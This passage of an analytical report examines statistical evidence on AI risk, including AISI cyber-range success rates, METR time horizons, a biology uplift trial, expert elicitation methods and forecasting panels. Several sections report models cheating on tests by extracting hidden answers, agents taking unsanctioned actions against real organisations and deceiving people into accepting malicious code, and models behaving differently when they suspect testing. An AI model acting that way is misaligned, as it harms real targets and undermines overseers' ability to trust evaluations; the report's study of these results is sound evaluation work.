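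The release example shows why this can work. The developer gave serious uplift a 10% chance and would release the model if that chance were below 6.7%. Suppose 98% of models with serious uplift pass an easy test, as do 60% of the others. A pass raises the probability of serious uplift only to 15%, so delay is still the better choice. A failure lowers it to 0.6%, so the developer can release the model and skip the expensive tests.

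This depends on the testers getting the model to perform at its best. If poor prompting made 30% of dangerous models fail the easy test, a model that failed would have a 7.7% chance of providing serious uplift, and the developer should still delay. It is therefore risky to rule out danger using a test run with little compute.

Mougan and colleagues admit that there is no agreed way to measure how informative an evaluation is. The value of information is one possible measure, but a regulator must first write down the decision and the losses. Mougan and colleagues' four criteria don't require this, so a test could meet all four and still have no value for the decision.

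### What ten attempts can show

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The observed success rate is 30%, but with only ten attempts, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this for a count of successes. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

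[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this gives an interval of about 11% to 60%. The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) works badly for small samples. After 10 failures in 10 attempts, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the testers had proved that success was impossible.

A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, for an interval of 31% to 83%. The observed rate had doubled, but the two intervals mostly overlap. If the versions were equally capable and produced nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better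 evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before.

Narrowing the interval takes many more attempts. AISI would need about 80 to estimate a rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points either way, and over 300 to estimate it to within 5 points. This would be expensive, because AISI gave each attempt a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

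Narrowing the interval might not be worth the expense. An attacker who can easily try many times doesn't need a high success rate. Even at 11% per attempt, the bottom of the first interval, ten independent attempts would give a 69% chance of at least one success. For a company with a weakly defended network, the right response is probably the same at 11% as at 60%. The difference matters much more where defenders would notice the first failed attempt and close the way in.

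A larger token budget might also have produced more successes, since AISI found that performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. The Wilson interval doesn't cover this possibility because it applies only to the success rate at that limit, which an attacker with more money could exceed.

### When 500 attempts are worth 91

The Wilson formula assumes independent attempts. Benchmarks often violate this, because testers run the same task several times or ask several questions about the same piece of code. A model that solves a task once is likely to solve it again, so a second attempt adds less information than an attempt at a new task.

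Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people from one household. If each task has m attempts and the correlation between results on the same task is ρ, then N attempts give roughly as much information as N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. If a tester runs 50 tasks ten times each and the correlation is 0.5, the 500 attempts are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. With a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 under the ordinary formula, which treats all 500 attempts as independent.

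More runs can't fully make up for having too few tasks. With six tasks and the same correlation, even unlimited runs would give no more precision than 12 independent attempts.

AISI uses its main set of short cyber tests to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes with a given reliability. The set includes six tasks of eight hours or more. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon at 80% reliability was 16 minutes. To calculate the uncertainty, AISI used a hierarchical bootstrap, in which it drew a random sample of its tasks, drew a random sample of runs, recalculated the horizon, and repeated this 1,000 times. Because the sample of tasks changes each time, the spread of the results reflects the small number of long tasks as well as random variation within each task.

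The method couldn't give precise estimates for the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI lifted its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If a model never fails, its results don't show how long a task must be before it starts to fail, so the intervals extended far above the estimates. AISI keeps the low token limit because without it success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do, which is a drawback when measuring danger.

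### When the scoring rule matters more than the sample

METR (2026) also uses time horizons, for software tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

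METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimate under the most generous rule is at least 24 times the usual one, but the interval around the usual estimate spans only a factor of eight, so it greatly understates the total uncertainty. Discarding the attempts, a seemingly neutral compromise, removed all the data for several of the long tasks and left an interval whose upper end is almost 900 times its lower end.

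The choice of scoring rule depends on what the user of the number wants to know, so more runs wouldn't settle it. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. An analyst concerned about agents that break rules should measure the cheating itself. Cheating is harder to interpret as evidence of dangerous capability, because breaking into a test's answer key takes some skill but doesn't show that the model could have done the original task.

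METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other OpenAI benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The time horizon had little influence on that judgement, which seems right for a number that can change 24-fold with the scoring rule. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

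### What the biology trial can exclude

All these tests measure what a model does alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models help people. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, without guidance, on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

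The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it, and either would be compatible with this result.

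The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a separate panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI gave no uplift.

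The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps. The researchers added this analysis post hoc because few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome they registered in advance. The AI group also did better on cell culture, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate.

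The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not multiply the success of novices like these by five or ten on a typical task. It does not rule out a doubling or no effect. If the trial's ratio applied to the earlier example of 20 groups that each attempt an attack with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.2 a year to 0.28, with a range from 0.15 to 0.52. The threefold increase assumed in that example would give 0.6, slightly above this range.

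The ratio may not carry over. Most of the volunteers were undergraduates, and the trial did not cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the tasks into one project. More experienced users might get better help from the same models. The models are also now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and a regulator would be making roughly that mistake by using it to clear a model from 2026.

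*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different figure for biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The lower end of that interval is almost equal to the upper end of the laboratory interval.

The two studies measured different outcomes in different people, so the gap has several possible causes. The most likely is that laboratory work takes more than correct answers. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. An analyst who applied the fourfold figure to the laboratory steps of an attack would probably overestimate the uplift, at least for mid-2025 models. But in the study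 by Zhang and colleagues, the AI models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the uplift could grow just because people learn to use the models better.

### Counting unwanted behaviour

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. To see the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, including trying to deceive people into accepting malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm.

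Ten in 122 is 8.2%, and the Wilson interval runs from about 4.5% to 14%. That is reasonably narrow, but what it describes is quite particular. AISI reports 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes one of the ten runs to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Mythos 5. The rates are as follows:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
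| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14% |

The overall figure therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model, and it would have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so one bad run made others more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its task. Both problems make the true uncertainty larger than the intervals suggest. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions, so multiplying 8.2% by the number of agents that businesses use wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how often it happens.

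The count was still enough to make AISI pause its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October 2026, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during the runs and resumed most of the work. It would presumably have done the same at a rate of 4.5% or 14%. A business deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised would need to know the rate in its own conditions, which these runs don't provide.

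Another count from the same summer looks far more reassuring. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. That is one in 47,000, against one in 12 at AISI. But AISI's agents all had internet access, while Anthropic's were supposed to have none and got it only through a configuration error. The relevant exposure is the number of runs in which a model could reach the internet, and dividing by all 141,006 runs gives a rate that mostly reflects how rarely the error occurred. (Incidents outside tests raise the same problem, which a later section takes up.)

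### Models that can tell they are in a test

The Anthropic incidents raise a problem that a larger sample doesn't solve. Anthropic explains that its model was told it was in a simulation without internet access. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noticed too, but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

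If a model's behaviour depends on whether it believes it is in a test, the rate in tests can be higher or lower than the rate in use. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone, so the test overstates the danger. But a model that suspects someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger. AISI could not establish when its agents in July understood that they were acting in the real world, so it is unclear whether its 8.2% is too high or too low.

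Suppose a model never misbehaves in 10,000 tests. If it recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves well for that reason, only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it will behave in use. If it recognises all of them, the tester has no such evidence. The tester would therefore need to know how often the model recognises a test, and asking the model is not a reliable way to find out.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its evaluation environment. METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because seeing this misconduct suggests that testers would also see something worse. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR says it could become more worried, since the model might only have learned to avoid detection. On this view, a fall in observed misconduct could mean that a model behaves better or that it hides misconduct better, and testers need to know how the developer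 trained and monitored the model to tell which.

### What can testers conclude from no failures?

The five other models in AISI's July runs took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs. The Wilson interval in the table ends at 8%, but when there are no failures, a simpler method called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure probability near 3/n, where n is the number of independent trials. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and e⁻³ is about 5%, so p is about 3/n.

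For 44 runs, the rule gives 6.8%, slightly lower than the Wilson limit because the rule puts the whole 5% on one side. The limit applies to the five models together. If the runs were split equally, each model would have about nine, and the upper limit for any one model would be nearly 30%.

Under the rule, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to support a claim that it is below 1 in a million. Testing to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

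*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates for software. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and an observer who knows nothing else starts with a flat prior over its failure rate. The probability that it will run for another T hours without failing is t/(t + T). After 1,000 hours, the observer should give it a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, and about a one in a thousand chance of surviving the next million. Confidence in the next million hours must therefore come from something other than the test. The paper also considers other sources, such as good engineering practice and analysis of a system's structure, and concludes that adding them to the tests still could not establish the reliability that the most critical systems require.

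Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run millions of test conversations in parallel. But a million conversations without a failure give an upper limit of 3 in a million on the failure rate, so a model that has ten million conversations a year could still fail up to 30 times a year. Lowering that limit to one failure in ten years would take 300 million test conversations without a failure.

Those tests would also have to resemble real use, including the behaviour of people trying to make the model fail, and the testers would have to notice every failure. If the developer then changed the model, the old results might no longer apply. AISI warns that estimates of what a model can do can change meaningfully with a later version.

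Testing is still useful for common failures. A few hundred trials can show that a failure rate is too high, and a few thousand can support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 where one failure does little damage. For rare and very harmful failures, a developer can depend less on the model's own reliability, for instance by restricting what an agent can access. The developer then has to estimate how well the restrictions work and how likely they are to fail at the same time as the model.

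## How far can expert judgement be trusted?

Tests of a model can't show how many groups will attempt an attack next year, or how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe by 2050, so analysts ask experts to estimate these quantities. Without a structured procedure, experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, defer to whoever has the most status, and answer different questions because they read a definition differently. An elicitation protocol is a procedure for questioning experts that is meant to reduce these problems.

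### From opinions to a number

The best-known protocol is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. The organisers send everyone a summary, and the experts may then revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method to compare AI risks. It explains that anonymity limits conformity and the influence of status, and that later rounds remove disagreements caused only by misunderstood definitions. However, agreement after three rounds is weak evidence of accuracy, since some experts may move towards the middle just because the others are there.

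The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) comes from ecology and biosecurity. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then says how confident she is that the true value lies in her range. The group discusses the differences with a facilitator, everyone answers again in private, and the facilitator pools the second answers, usually with a plain average.

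If experts state how confident they are in their ranges, an analyst can convert the ranges to the same confidence level and compare them. Suppose an expert thinks a filter misses 8% of harmful requests, with a range of 4% to 14% and 60% confidence. To convert this to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the estimate to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 8 − 4 × 80/60, or 2.7%, and the upper end 8 + 6 × 80/60, or 16%. This rule of thumb can produce impossible values, such as a negative rate, which the analyst has to cut off.

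How experts' estimates are combined can matter as much as which experts are chosen. Suppose five experts put the chance of serious uplift from a model at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 7.3%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and gives 1.6%. In the earlier release example, the break-even probability was 6.7%, so a developer who used the mean would delay the model and one who used the median would release it. The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. The median protects against one careless answer, but it would still be 1% if the most worried expert had said 99%.

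### Weighting experts by their record

These methods weight every expert equally. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke, a mathematician at TU Delft, proposed weighting experts by how well they do on test questions instead. His method is known as the classical model.

The analysts prepare about ten or more questions from the experts' field whose answers they know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives the values that she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, the truth will fall into the bins about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

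The calibration score compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the observed shares, sᵢ. The discrepancy is

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match. For a calibrated expert and N questions, 2ND approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a high score is good.

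An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. The score for each question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is bin i's share of the whole range of plausible answers. If that range is 0 to 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who gives 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04. The analyst multiplies each expert's average information score by their calibration score, then scales the products to add up to 100% to get the weights.

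The table shows two invented experts who each answered ten questions. B's ranges are narrower, but six of the ten true values fell outside them.

| Expert | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 99.6% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0.4% |

Calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds, while information scores usually differ much less, so experts can't make up for overconfidence by sounding precise. Many studies also give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, such as 0.05. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' full distributions.

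With only ten questions, the calibration score is sensitive to chance. If one true value had fallen below A's lowest number instead of just above her median, her score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31.

A fairer test of performance weights sets them with some of the questions and scores the result on the others, because they nearly always beat equal weights on the questions used to set them. Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies in 2008 and found no significant advantage over equal weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 newer studies. They set the weights with 80% of the questions, and performance weights had the higher product of calibration and information in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to performance weights would occur less than once in a thousand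 times.

Colson and Cooke also found that performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights on the held-out questions. Performance weights still scored higher overall because their distributions were about twice as informative. This is an advantage if a decision depends on narrowing a range, but an analyst who mainly fears overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights. The comparison also used Cooke's own scoring rule, which favours a method designed around it.

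For AI, finding good test questions is the harder problem. Analysts can find some about attackers' success rates or the cost of data breaches, but nobody can write ten questions about past AI catastrophes. The two large panels below weight all their members equally.

### What the panels of 2025 and 2026 estimate

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a series of monthly surveys in which FRI asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and think-tank staff.

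Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. One question concerned an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. (LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses appear in a later section, beside the recorded losses.)

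Panelists answered a separate question about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. They gave one answer assuming slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and another assuming rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians. Those that don't assume a rate of progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

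| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the estimates for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters argued that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

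Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts rated only the risks within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a civilisation-scale intangible harm (e.g. global democratic collapse).

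Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific measures. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the mean probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
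| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

The experts estimated that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm. The intervals describe only how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts. The ranking is also less certain than it looks, because the average severity of the five risks ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The effect of mitigations is even less clear, because Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to imagine the measures themselves, and different experts probably imagined different ones.

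### Can both panels be right?

The LEAP experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, while the Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone over almost the same period. The second estimate is about 70 times the first, but the same person could hold both views because the two studies define catastrophe differently. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of the world's population, which is over 800 million people. The Delphi threshold is one million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output.

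LEAP's smaller harm event is a better comparison. It has the same $100 billion threshold and a much lower death threshold, so it should be at least as likely as a Delphi catastrophe that involves deaths or money. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031, though the product of two medians is only a rough guide to what the panel thinks. The 16% estimate lies between the Delphi figures for dangerous capabilities, 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. LEAP's panelists forecast the actual future, which may include some mitigations, so the panels seem compatible for this one risk.

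The other 23 risks make agreement harder. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% with independent risks and 10% with completely overlapping ones. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. Some categories also overlap by definition. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

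The Delphi figures might also be higher for other reasons that involve no disagreement about the future. The Delphi figures include intangible harms, which LEAP's event does not. They also describe harm over five years, so an expert could reach $100 billion by adding up many small losses, whereas LEAP asked about an event. This could matter a lot, since some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, which is why Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot. Finally, the Delphi figures are means and LEAP's are medians, and a few very worried experts can pull up a mean.

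Some real disagreement probably remains. The Delphi study accepted people who nominated themselves and asked them only about their own fields. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both choices may have favoured more worried experts. Neither panel published the joint forecast that would show how large the disagreement is.

A regulator should therefore not read 21.5% as the chance of a million deaths. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss meets the threshold on the Delphi scale, and the financial criterion is often easier to meet. Treating the two as equal values each life at $100,000, far below the figure governments normally use. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. That is plausible for a million deaths, but much less so for a financial loss of $100 billion spread across the world.

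### How accurate have the forecasters been?

The Brier score is the most common measure of a forecast's accuracy. For a single yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens and 20% to one that doesn't scores 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.2² = 0.04, for an average of 0.065. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

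The Forecasting Research Institute's longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers.

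The AI questions went badly. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Both groups also underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
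| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these four events had been independent, the outcomes would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so the evidence in the experts' favour is closer to one surprise than to four. Both groups expected too little progress in AI but too much in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

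Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed current trends would continue. The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median was more accurate than the no-change rule, but it was not more accurate than the trend rule.

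### Why this says little about disasters

The same forecasters also estimated the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among the 30 AI experts who answered, according to Hadshar's account of the tournament, written with FRI. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave 5% to a similar question, but they are a different group, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

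FRI found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of the forecasters had no distinctive view of that risk. A developer who wanted to weight experts by their record, as in Cooke's model, would therefore get little help from these 38 questions.

The skill that earns a good score in the tournament may also be of little use for forecasting disasters. FRI explains that the no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who assumes that dramatic events won't happen will score well on these questions even without understanding what causes such events.

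Scores also barely reflect differences between small probabilities. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.01% and the experts' was 0.35%, a 35-fold difference that could matter greatly to a regulator. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores for that question will differ by about 0.00001. A forecaster who raises an ordinary forecast from 60% to 65% improves their score by about 3,000 times that amount if the event happens.

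More questions would help if the events were alike and independent. Suppose one forecaster gives each event a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. If none of 300 such events occurs, that result is 15 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Insurers can collect data like this for car accidents, but nobody can for AI catastrophes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concluded that ordinary forecasting tournaments fit existential risk poorly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

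The tournament tried a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more if they came close. People who did well at this gave lower estimates of catastrophe: for 2100, the median was 3% among the best fifth of the experts, compared with 12% among all the experts. This might mean that better judges of evidence are less worried, but the best fifth was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests this could be because superforecasters are a small social group whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

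Survey questions that ask experts to predict other people's answers are also easy to misreport, because a prediction that most of a panel will choose an answer can be mistaken for a probability that the answer is true. After the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *Introducing LEAP*, a reader found an error in how the report handled a question of this kind, and FRI revised it.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now plans a better test using LEAP. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, it wants to identify the panelists who are most accurate about AI progress and see what else they believe. That could show whether people who understand how fast AI is developing also worry more about it. It wouldn't show whether the worry is justified, because someone can accurately predict what AI will be able to do and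 still misjudge how people will defend themselves.

### Forecasts by language models

In September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by language models. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks, with at most one model from each family. The first ensemble consisted of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and two from Anthropic, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the dashboard runs weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO's estimate is the unweighted median of the four. (SaferAI's cyber models also use language models as simulated experts, but to estimate the parts of an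 attack.)

The table compares the first estimates, from 10 September 2026, with LEAP's expert medians. In both cases, a catastrophe means an event that kills about a tenth or more of the world's population.

| Catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
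| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

AIRO's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next 12 months is 0.01%. Combined with its estimate for 2030, this implies a risk of about 0.14% a year after the first year, which is 14 times as high. With progress in AI capability over the next six months set at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

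The models' forecasts for 2050 vary widely, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). But the models are less independent than four experts would normally be, because they come from only two companies and were trained on much of the same text. A model that searches the web may also find published forecasts, including LEAP's. Agreement between AIRO and human panels is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

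The main argument for taking these estimates seriously is that AI systems have become good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tests this skill with ForecastBench. Epoch AI explains that its questions are about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half from databases on subjects such as prices and armed conflicts. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

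FRI attaches substantial caveats to this result. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation, and FRI plans a new round of human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same criticism more forcefully, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer.

Another problem is that good scores on ForecastBench's market questions may come partly from staying close to the current market price, which entrants are given. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that, of the entrants with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than that price and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of entrants. Forecasters can't rely on a market price in the same way when estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe in 2050, because no reliable one exists.

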